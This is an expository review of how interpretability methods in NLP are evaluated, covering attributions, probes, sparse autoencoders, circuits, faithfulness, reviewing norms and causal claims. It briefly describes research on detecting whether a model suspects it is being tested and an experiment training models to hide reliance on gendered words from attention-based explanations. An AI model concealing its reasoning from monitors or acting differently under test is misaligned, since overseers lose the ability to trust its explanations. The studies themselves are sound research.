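# Evaluating Interpretability Methods in NLP and Justifying the Choice of Evaluation

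## Interpretability methods in NLP and what it means to evaluate them

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, in tasks such as translation, question answering, and sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Neural networks now do most of this work, but nobody can tell why a network gave one answer and not another by reading its millions or billions of numerical weights. Interpretability research tries to explain why. An interpretability method takes a model, and often a particular input, and returns an explanation of what the model did or how it works inside. Evaluating the method means finding out whether its explanations can be believed, or are at least useful, and researchers have no settled way of doing either.

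Suppose a sentiment classifier estimates the probability that a film review is positive, and returns 0.90 for "The plot is dull but the acting is superb". An interpretability method then marks "but", "acting" and "superb" as the three most important of the nine words. Most readers would find this reasonable, because "superb" is praise, "acting" is what is being praised, and "but" signals that something will outweigh the complaint about the plot. However, the marking alone does not show whether the classifier arrived at 0.90 in anything like that way.

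*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, distinguishes what information a model encodes from why it made a certain prediction. For example, a translation model may encode the syntax tree of a sentence without using it to translate. Much of the trouble with evaluation begins when someone presents evidence of what a model encodes as an explanation of its predictions.

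### Five kinds of explanation

The three marked words are a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each input word by its importance to the output. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, describe several ways to compute the scores. A gradient method measures how much the output would change under a tiny change to each word's numerical representation. LIME makes many altered copies of the sentence, for instance by masking words, and records the classifier's probability for each copy. It then fits a simple logistic regression to the results and uses the regression's weights as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a result among players, and treats the words as the players. The exact calculation requires every combination of present and absent words, which is 512 combinations for nine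 words and far too many for a paragraph, so in practice SHAP approximates it. Some researchers instead use a model's attention weights as importance scores, but others dispute this practice.

Any attribution implies that the output depended more on the marked words than on the rest, but the meaning of "depended" varies somewhat between methods. A word can matter a good deal and still have a zero gradient. The usual gradient score also has no sign, so a high score for "but" would not show whether the word raised or lowered the 0.90.

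A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. In the notation of Belinkov (2021), *Probing Classifiers*, the original model $f$ maps a text $x$ to an output, $f_l(x)$ is its internal representation at layer $l$, and the probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$. In Belinkov's example, $f$ classifies sentiment and $z$ is part of speech, so a probe on the film-review classifier might identify "superb" as an adjective. A successful probe supports the claim that the activations contain this information in a form another classifier can extract, but it does not show that the sentiment classifier uses it. Researchers train $g$ after $f$, and, as Belinkov points out, the task $f$ was built for is no longer part of the experiment when they measure $g$'s accuracy.

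Researchers using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) don't have to choose the property in advance. An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h} = b + Dz$, where each column of $D$ is one feature and $b$ is a constant offset. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few non-zero coefficients. It doesn't require features to be meaningful to people, so a human or another model has to label them afterwards, typically from the texts that activate each feature most strongly. One feature in the film-review classifier might be labelled "positive sentiment". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a review of 138 studies, uses sentiment to show that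 such a label doesn't settle what the feature does. The feature may predict sentiment, it may let a researcher change the sentiment of the output by turning it up, or it may be part of how the model itself reaches its decision about sentiment. Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the others, so each needs its own test.

A circuit explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal components. *MechRL* (2026), a paper on automating the search for circuits, treats a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between word positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Its edges carry the output of one component to the input of another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) defines a circuit as the subgraph that best reproduces the full model's behaviour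 on some task. Proposing a circuit therefore means claiming that the rest of the model hardly matters for that task. Circuit researchers test this claim by replacing all activations outside the circuit with activations from a different input and measuring how closely the output still matches the full model's. They call this score "faithfulness", which can confuse newcomers because the word generally covers a good deal more in NLP than matching an output.

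Models can also explain their outputs in words. The film-review model might write that praise for the acting outweighs the complaint about the plot. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that answer first and explain afterwards, systems that write the explanation first and draw the answer from it, and systems that produce both together. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, is similar, although its inventors mainly wanted better answers. Anyone who offers one of these texts as an explanation is claiming that the reasons it gives actually produced the output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that a model can give those reasons, because it writes the explanation by the same process that made the prediction and has no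 access to information about how it made that prediction.

A newer kind of written explanation is generated from the activations in an attempt to avoid this problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in text and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description alone, with a higher reward for a more accurate reconstruction. The claim here is that the activation carries the content the description mentions. The descriptions sometimes contain falsehoods. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

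### Why there is no answer key

Readers can check some claims in an explanation against the input text, but they cannot check most of what they want to know from it this way. To evaluate a sentiment classifier, a researcher has people label reviews as positive or negative and counts how often the classifier agrees with them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that explanations cannot be evaluated by comparison with human labels, because people cannot judge whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. If they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of gold explanations to score against. Annotators who underline the decisive words in a film review record how people read it, which may differ from how the model classifies it.

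The gold label for the review doesn't help either, because it shows only that the review is positive, not how the classifier reached its prediction. A useful method must also explain the classifier's mistakes, not just its correct predictions.

This argument holds for the models that people actually want explained, but not quite for all models. Understanding comes in degrees, and an experimenter who has built a rule into the training data or the model knows at least that part of the answer.

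Without a known correct explanation to compare against, even an odd-looking explanation is hard to learn from. Lyu and colleagues describe an attribution in which a sentiment model appears to rely mainly on words like "the" and "a", and hardly at all on "awesome" and "great". The attribution may be wrong, or the model may have picked up some accident of its training data. In the running example, the doubtful word is "but". The classifier may have learned that a "but" late in a review tends to come before praise, or the word's high score may be an artifact of the attribution method, and the heat-map alone cannot distinguish the two. The same uncertainty applies to "superb", though people are less inclined to question it.

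So researchers test indirectly. They work out what should happen if the explanation were right, and check whether it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether their descriptions could show that a model suspected it was being tested when it had not said so. They had no ground truth, because no one can observe what a model believes. Instead, they compared test transcripts with ordinary user traffic, and rewrote test inputs to look more realistic. The descriptions mentioned a test more often for the test transcripts, and less often after the rewriting. This is decent evidence that the measure as a whole tracks how test-like an input is, but much weaker evidence that any single description is true. All indirect tests leave a similar gap between what is measured and what is claimed, which is why Sun calls the existing tests of faithfulness proxies, each with its own assumptions.

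### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable the explanation seems to people. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince nobody because nobody could understand it. If one instead asked the intended readers which words they would rely on and presented their answer as the explanation of the model, they would find it entirely plausible, even though it would have nothing to do with the model.

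Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition, and authors tend to define it through whichever test they run. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it has to be a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies and loses information, so it will not match the model on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs, and they allow that one method might be faithful enough on film reviews but not on question answering. Plausibility varies with the reader. In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, a lay person finds a medical explanation full of technical terms convincing, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is bad.

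Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do real harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about recidivism (whether a defendant will offend again) and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reasoned. Suppose the explanation lists earlier convictions, but the prediction was in fact based on the defendant's race. An absurd explanation would have given the judge a reason to set the prediction aside, and with no explanation the judge would at least have known that the grounds were missing. A plausible but unfaithful explanation gives the judge a convincing reason that isn't the real basis for the prediction, and a defence lawyer who contests that reason is arguing against the wrong thing. Jacovi and Goldberg write that this "may be the worst-case scenario". Lyu and colleagues cite experiments on recidivism, college admission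 and credit in which unfaithful explanations could hide a model's reliance on features such as race and gender.

The example depends on what the judge thinks the explanation is. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's written explanations as arguments to weigh rather than as reports of how the model reasoned. A judge who checked the convictions against the case file, and gave the prediction only as much weight as they supported, would be much safer. But few people who see a prediction alongside its explanation are likely to be this disciplined.

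Usefulness is how much an explanation improves someone's performance on a task, such as finding a model's errors. Sun calls this utility, and Herrewijnen and colleagues use the term actionability for how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and take concrete action. An explanation can be useful without accurately describing how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlighted text played no part in the model's decisions.

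Jacovi and Goldberg's users benefit from acting on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that nobody can safely act on one. But these users benefit only because their task is to decide when to trust the output. A developer who used the same highlights to repair the model would waste a lot of time. An explanation's usefulness depends on who is using it and for what, so a result from one task can't be assumed to hold for another without checking.

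### The first BlackboxNLP workshop

The first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language, took place at EMNLP in October 2018 and drew 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. In their report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), the organisers Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen wrote that there was "no consensus on the best way of evaluating" the techniques presented. A number of papers had only checked whether the results had face validity and matched what people already believed. The organisers thought this was a helpful first step that needed more rigorous quantitative work to support it.

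Some of the work they describe relied on intuition. Krug and Stober studied a speech recognition network and concluded, from looking at the output, that explanations of its single decisions rarely gave interpretable patterns. But a pattern that no person can interpret may still be the one the network uses. Wallace and colleagues proposed a new way of scoring word importance and showed that its scores agreed better with human perception than scores based on the classifier's ordinary confidence, which is evidence of plausibility. They also showed that the method picked up known flaws in a dataset, which is better evidence because other researchers had established the flaws independently. More generally, Alishahi and colleagues noted that when an explanation matches what a person would consider a reasonable basis for a decision, it does not follow that the model decided on that basis.

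Researchers now commonly delete the highlighted words, or everything except them, and measure how the prediction changes. Sun also lists studies of how explanations support people's decisions among the common methods. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) proposed a shared benchmark for claims about a model's internals. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) opened it to competing teams (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2026 encourages random baselines, effect sizes, and tests across datasets and models.

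## Why authors are expected to justify their evaluation

There are so many indirect tests to choose from that a good score on one means little until the authors explain why that test bears on their claim. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) wrote: "The claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." They thought researchers relied too much on the feeling that "you'll know it when you see it". Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared that a class of models, such as sparse linear models, was interpretable and then looked for the best model in that class.

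Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a paper's evaluation should match its claim. Most reviewers, they note, would criticise a paper about a system's reliability that reports only its accuracy. By the same reasoning, authors who claim that their explanations help doctors diagnose a disease should test them on doctors, or at least on people doing a closely related task. Authors who claim only to have made a model sparser can measure sparsity without human subjects.

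### Reviewing rules for all NLP papers

The main NLP conferences get their reviews from ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared service of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Its reviewer guidelines list common problems in papers, each with a code that reviewers and authors can cite in discussion. ARR added the list in October 2024 and based it partly on the checklist that authors complete for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In that checklist, which *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reproduces, authors have to confirm that their main claims reflect the paper's contributions and scope.

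None of the ARR codes mentions interpretability. They apply as much to a paper on machine translation as to one on sparse autoencoders, but an interpretability paper could clearly be faulted under them.

| Code | Problem that reviewers look for | How it could arise with the film-review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Language models act as evaluators without enough validation | A language model rates how well the label "positive sentiment" fits an SAE feature, and nobody has checked its ratings |
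| M4 | Authors give no reason for their selection of models and benchmarks, or one unrelated to their claims | Authors test an attribution method on a single classifier and don't say why they chose it |
| R1 | Authors present the best result from an unknown number of trials | Authors try several metrics and report the one on which their method wins |
| R2 | The sample does not represent the population in the claim | A result on short film reviews becomes a claim about text classification |
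| R4 | Authors overclaim, for instance by inferring "understanding" from a benchmark without validating that construct | A high score on a deletion test becomes proof that the method "reveals the model's reasoning" |
| G2 | Authors rely on a bad precedent | Authors measure faithfulness by agreement with human annotators because earlier papers did |
| G4 | Key terms are vague and have no definition | Authors call an explanation "faithful" and never say what they mean |

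M4 comes closest to requiring authors to justify their evaluation. Reviewers check that authors explain their selection of models and benchmarks and connect the reason directly to the scope of their contributions. But a deletion score is neither a model nor a benchmark. An author could carefully explain the choice of three sentiment datasets and satisfy M4 without ever saying why deleting words tests faithfulness. To ask for that explanation, a reviewer has to turn to R4, or to R3, which requires authors to support every claim with evidence or argument or mark it as speculation. This is a sensible reading of the guidelines, but ARR doesn't state it explicitly.

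G2 probably matters more in interpretability than in most of NLP, because authors without a standard test tend to copy each other's evaluations. A reviewer may object that an earlier paper's method was unsound from the start, that someone has since disproved it, or that it no longer reflects best practice. The reviewer should discuss the objection with the authors and record in the review why the discussion did or didn't change their mind. Citing previous work that used the same metric is therefore only part of a justification, and a reviewer is entitled to ask for more.

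ACL Rolling Review (ARR) uses terms from interpretability evaluation in one place, *Area Keywords at ARR* (2024), which lists "explanation faithfulness" and "human-subject application-grounded evaluations" under its interpretability area. "Application-grounded" is Doshi-Velez and Kim's term for tests with real users doing real tasks. But the keywords only help authors decide where to submit.

### What venues asked of interpretability papers in 2026

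The calls that do name interpretability evaluation mostly invite work on it. ACL chose "Explainability of NLP Models" as the special theme of its 2026 conference. It had no evaluation standard to impose, so in its call it asked how researchers can evaluate an explanation rigorously, which metrics reliably measure faithfulness and plausibility, and whether one framework could serve different model architectures. The program chairs report in the proceedings, ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), that the theme attracted 124 submissions. That was about 1% of the 12,148 papers submitted to the conference, although ACL also had a regular interpretability track. The main conference accepted 29 of the theme papers, and Findings, its companion publication, accepted another 27.

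In 2025, BlackboxNLP listed the evaluation of explanation methods among its topics. For 2026, it went further and announced a special track on reproducibility and reliability, for papers of up to six pages that reproduce an established interpretability result and then test it more rigorously. Its reasons were that popular analysis methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, and that some interesting findings about BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, may hold only for particular datasets or models. To address these problems, the organisers encourage random baselines, which show whether a method finds "structure" where there is none; effect sizes, which show whether the difference from the baseline is big enough to matter; and tests on other datasets and models, which show how far a finding extends.

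A related contest, the Reproducibility Challenge from BlackboxNLP (2026), invited teams to pick a published paper and strengthen its baselines, remove parts of its method to see which ones matter, or test the method on new models and tasks. Teams could also re-evaluate the results with different metrics, including human judgements of practical usefulness. The organisers wrote that such work often has no suitable venue because its scope is narrow, and they welcomed negative results.

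Some venues have firm rules about disclosing limitations. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) warned authors that the workshop, held at NeurIPS, would not accept work that downplayed or omitted significant limitations. Since its December 2023 cycle, ACL Rolling Review has rejected, without review, any paper that lacks a Limitations section. An author can follow both rules by admitting that a metric is imperfect, without explaining why it was the right one to use.

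Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit demand in *Position*, an ICML position paper, where they argue that authors should justify their metrics by the practical interventions those metrics support. Their five-point checklist for explainability papers covers definitions, falsifiable claims, faithfulness, practical application, and evaluation with users in the intended setting. For faithfulness, they ask for tests that fit the explanation's stated purpose, and a picture of the explanation doesn't count. No venue has to adopt the checklist, and they concede that a single paper may not satisfy every item.

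### The argument for justification

The argument behind these demands has five premises:

1. For most models, nobody has a correct explanation to compare with.
2. An explanation can be plausible or useful without being faithful.
3. Every metric rests on assumptions that may not hold.
4. Metrics disagree, so an author who is free to choose can pick a flattering one.
5. Readers may act on the result.

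The conclusion is that authors should say which property they claim for their explanations and why their test is evidence of it.

There is no answer key for checking an interpretability method's explanations, so authors must argue that their score supports their claim. An explanation can be plausible, useful or faithful without being all three, so an argument that works for one of these properties can fail for another.

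Robustness tests are a good example. A researcher makes a small change to an input, checks that the model's output stays about the same, and marks the explanation down if the explanation changes. This assumes that the model reached both outputs in the same way. Lyu and colleagues imagine an image classifier that recognises one cat by the shape of its body and a nearly identical cat by its ears. An accurate explanation would differ between the two pictures, so the test would penalise it. Lyu and colleagues therefore advise against using robustness to measure faithfulness, but they still think it worth measuring because people find stable explanations easier to understand. Since a robustness score is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful but fairly good evidence that it is easy to understand, readers can't tell which claim the score is meant to support unless the authors say.

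Another test requires that two models with the same output for every input receive the same explanation. Lyu and colleagues reject this test too, because different sorting algorithms return identical lists by quite different procedures. Explanations of how these algorithms work should therefore differ.

The evidence that metrics disagree comes mainly from the same survey, in which Lyu and colleagues found that studies typically evaluate faithfulness with a single test, sometimes one with doubtful assumptions, so their results are often incompatible. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe the same problem for heat-maps of important inputs. Researchers have tested these maps by randomising the model's weights, by altering the input, and by retraining the model without the supposedly important features. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so whether it counts as "faithful" depends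 on which test the researchers ran.

Choosing a metric after seeing the results can make a new method look better than it is. Suppose a new attribution method is no better than an old one, and each of five metrics is equally likely to favour either. If the metrics were independent, the chance that at least one favoured the new method would be $1 - (1/2)^5$, or about 97%. Real metrics overlap, so the true chance is lower, but a reader who sees only the favourable metric cannot tell how many others the authors tried.

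None of this shows that authors choose metrics to make their methods look good. Lyu and colleagues report what authors typically do, not why, and habit or convenience would produce much the same literature. But the argument requires only that authors are free to choose their metrics, which is well supported. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve, so at least 45% claimed to test faithfulness without such a definition. These figures are rough, since the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of just 25 answers. A paper can also define its aim clearly in ordinary words. Still, the figures suggest that many authors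 leave readers to work out how the test relates to the aim.

Requiring a justification only partly solves the problem, because an author who has found a metric that favors their method can usually find a reason for it afterwards. Defining faithfulness before the evaluation would make this harder. Lyu and colleagues recommend doing so for a different reason, to make results easier to compare, and they also ask authors to state where a test's assumptions fail. Still, even a reason invented late is better than none, because it gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

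The last premise determines how strict the demand should be. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models to pay very little attention to words like "he" and "she" while still relying on them. Someone who took the attention weights as an explanation could have concluded that the model had no gender bias and deployed it. Practitioners are not well placed to catch such errors. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 15 said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small and may over-represent people who like explanations, but it gives little reason to hope that users will correct a weak evaluation later.

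Other researchers also build on published results. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods were inconsistent. Lan and colleagues think such confusion keeps interpretability findings out of medical AI and autonomous systems, where nobody can certify that the findings are valid.

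### Would a shared benchmark make this unnecessary?

If the problem is that authors choose their own tests, the field could agree on a standard set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, identifies incompatible metrics and hand-picked examples as obstacles to progress. It proposes a common framework with five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. If every paper reported all five, a paragraph defending the choice of metric might seem unnecessary.

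Requiring every paper to report the same metrics would probably prevent selective reporting better than requiring justification. An author can always write a paragraph in favour of a convenient metric, but a bad score on a required metric is harder to hide. Authors would still have to explain what the scores mean. If a method does well on stability and badly on causal validity, they have to say which one their claim depends on. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that without a precise target, even well-designed metrics may validate structure no more meaningful than a random baseline. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't want a single universal benchmark for tests with people, because the users, their tasks and the criteria for success differ between domains.

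A benchmark would still save a lot of work. Its builders would justify most of the evaluation once, including the reliability of its metrics, which can't be assumed. Later authors would only have to show that the benchmark tests the kind of claim they are making. Two sentences might be enough to show this in a paper that proposes a circuit and evaluates it on MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues.

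### Should exploratory work be exempt?

Researchers exploring a model often don't know what they will find, so they can hardly choose a suitable test in advance. Moshkovitz and colleagues raise several similar arguments against their own position. Many current methods may be so flawed that building theory around them is wasted effort. Informal methods can give practitioners useful results now, while theoretical foundations may take years to develop. And in deep learning, working methods came before the theory, which still lags behind them.

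They argue that the comparison with deep learning fails because its researchers had a clear signal of progress in measurable improvements to predictive performance. This seems right. Researchers could see that a new architecture worked even if they were quite wrong about why. They have no equivalent measure for a new explanation method, and evaluation was supposed to provide one.

Authors doing exploratory work can make smaller claims, so they don't need an exemption from justifying their evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept tests without human subjects for methods that are not yet mature. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that promise to help particular users, and largely spare research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomed inconclusive work as long as the authors documented its weaknesses. ARR lets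 authors speculate if they label the speculation, and mention ambitious goals if they make clear that they haven't reached them. A researcher who reports only that an SAE feature is active on praise in film reviews needs little more than a fair sample of texts, but would have to intervene on the feature to claim that the classifier uses it to reach its decision.

### Does the demand give reviewers a pretext?

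A reviewer who dislikes a paper can always name a metric it didn't use or attack the one it did, since every metric has known weaknesses. Such dismissals are a realistic worry. *LazyReview* (2025) is a dataset for detecting lazy criticism, drawn from 684 ARR reviews of 476 papers and organised by ARR's own list of bad reasons to criticise a paper. ARR also tells its reviewers about two experiments in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two sets of reviewers. The two sets were fairly consistent in rejecting weak papers, but their decisions on the rest agreed no better than chance. Another criterion that calls for judgement could make this worse.

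The ARR guidelines restrict reviewers as well as authors. Under H13, "a paper only needs to present sufficient evidence for the claim", so reviewers can suggest further experiments but not reject a paper for lacking them. A reviewer who thinks the claim fails without a particular comparison has to explain why. That the authors could have done something else counts as a weakness only if their choice stops them from answering their research question, their framing is misleading, or the question isn't worth asking (H15). Reviewers should not copy the Limitations section into their list of weaknesses, because this would punish authors for the candour ARR requires (H16). Similarly, a reviewer who would have picked other models or benchmarks should accept the authors' selection if it suits their claims (M4).

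Suppose a paper claims that an attribution method finds the words the film-review classifier relies on, and tests this by deleting the highlighted words. A reviewer who asks for a user study is making a suggestion under H13, because the paper claims nothing about users. Another reviewer points out that deletion leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, which alone might lower the classifier's confidence. Both reviewers want more evidence, but only the second has identified a problem with the paper's conclusion, so the authors have to answer that objection. An area chair, who oversees the reviews, can see this difference much more easily when the authors have stated their claim and their reason for choosing the test.

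Whether this protects authors depends on the area chairs. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report problems such as an unjustified request for experiments, and the area chair decides whether the report has merit. The January 2026 cycle had 1,434 area chairs for 10,518 submissions, and ACL's program chairs describe delays at several stages. Some area chairs will not have had time to read such reports carefully.

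## Stating the claim and choosing a test that fits it

The claim that a film-review classifier "relies on sentiment words" is too vague for a test to contradict. If deleting "superb" hardly changes the prediction, an author can reply that other words made up for it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, see the shortage of specific, falsifiable hypotheses as the main obstacle to reliable work in the field.

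The first step is therefore to express the claim in terms of a quantity whose value could show the claim to be wrong. Statisticians use the term estimand for the quantity that would answer a question if it could be computed exactly. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's probability that review $x$ is positive, and $x_{-w}$ the same review without the word $w$. If the claim is that "superb" mattered in one review, the estimand is $f(x)-f(x_{-w})$. If the claim is that the classifier relies on "superb" in general, the estimand is the average of this difference over many reviews containing the word, $\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)-f(x_{-w})]$, and one striking review is poor evidence about that average. The author should also decide in advance which result would refute the claim, such as an average drop no larger than the drop from deleting a random word.

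According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim about a model's internals needs a stable unit to intervene on, a predictable effect, and clear criteria for success or failure. For example, an author who labels an SAE feature "positive sentiment" would have to show that it behaves as the same unit across reviews, and say beforehand how much turning it up should raise the probability of a positive prediction.

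### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder, and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Let $h$ be the model's representation at some layer, and let $y=1$ if the model refuses and $y=0$ if it complies.

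The lowest rung is association. A researcher records $h$ and $y$ for a set of prompts and checks whether $h$ helps predict refusal, i.e. whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both $h$ and the decision to refuse.

To rule that out, the researcher has to intervene by replacing $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ and letting the rest of the network run as usual, then compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the ordinary refusal rate. Pearl's $do$ indicates that someone set the value rather than observed it. If the rate changes, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, since intervening at other layers may also change refusal, and the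 result may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

A counterfactual question is about one past case. Suppose a prompt $x_0$ got past the safeguards, and the researcher wants to know which change to the activations would have made the model refuse it. The answer applies only to that run. To extend it to other prompts, the researcher needs a structural model, an account of which variables depend on which.

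The top two rungs, intervention and counterfactual, are closer together in interpretability than in medicine. A researcher can rerun a language model on the same prompt with one activation changed, but a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual also requires deciding what to hold fixed, and they leave open when activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run, counts as a counterfactual. For most authors, the important boundary is the lower one, between finding information in a model and showing that the model uses it.

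### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how well the language of interpretability papers matches the evidence. They took 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 from the main machine-learning and NLP venues, their workshops and preprint servers, without formally stratifying the sample. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, extracted 186 claims from the papers and gave each claim two rungs, one for what the method can establish (association for probing, intervention for ablation) and one for what the wording asserts. A claim had a potential gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

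Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap. The gap was one rung for 41.1% of the claims, typically because the paper described a patching result as "the circuit". It was two rungs for 12.4%, as when a paper trained a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something. Gaps were about as common in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain them.

People did little of the annotating. They defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples that guided the model, and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers, in which 84% of the claims needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then classified all the claims independently. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. The models reached 0.66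 on the rung of the method but only 0.56 on the rung of the claim. Since the models all learned from much the same literature, their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

Joshi and colleagues warn that the wording may reflect convention in the field. "The circuit" can simply mean the circuit the authors found, and many people write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from". The audit also ignored hedges, so it scored "may encode" the same as "encodes". When the researchers reclassified the 12 claims whose gap rested only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. They conclude that between 47% and 54% of claims are worded more strongly than their method supports, and ask readers not to treat this as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

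Even that range looks too narrow. The seven models found gaps in 34.4% to 65.6% of claims, and Opus 4.5 itself found them in only 41.9% with a fixed prompt. The paper also treats the key verb "encodes" inconsistently. The audit counted it as a counterfactual claim, while the paper's checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Although the audit is weak evidence about how many authors overclaim, it is good evidence that these verbs have no settled meaning, which is reason enough for authors to define them.

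Under the checklist, an author whose claim is stronger than the method supports either adds an experiment or weakens the wording. For the claim "the model encodes sentiment in layer 6", the author could change the relevant part of layer 6 and report the effect on the output, or write "sentiment is decodable from layer 6" instead. Authors also list the alternative explanations they haven't ruled out, such as that a probe might be using the length of the text, and say where the result applies, for instance to one model and one grammatical construction in English.

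Even a suitable experiment rests on assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to list these assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed. With activation patching, for example, authors assume that the patch doesn't activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. None of the ten hand-picked papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions, and five treated a good score on a metric as causal support without discussing them. A follow-up on 30 papers also found no such section, but the two human coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so this result is weak evidence about the papers' main text.

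### Queries, admissible explanations and error

Naming the rung leaves a good deal open. Two authors who both intervene can still disagree because they made different interventions or looked for different kinds of explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose that authors specify an interpretability question in three parts:

- $\mu$, a distribution over the queries that the explanation must answer
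- $\mathcal{E}$, the set of admissible explanations
- $D$, the measure of error between the explanation's answer and the true one

If $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the answer that one gets from the model itself and $S_e(q)$ is the answer predicted from explanation $e$, the quality of $e$ is its expected error,

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big],$$

and the best explanation is the member of $\mathcal{E}$ with the smallest $L_\mu$. Familiar metrics turn out to be special cases. The first two rows below are from Méloux and colleagues, and the third applies the scheme to the film-review classifier.

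| Explanation | Queries | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Which value of the property goes with this activation? | Linear maps | Classification loss |
| Circuit | What is the output after ablating everything outside the candidate? | Subgraphs of the model | KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are |
| Word scores | What is the probability when certain words are missing? | A constant plus one score per word | Squared difference |

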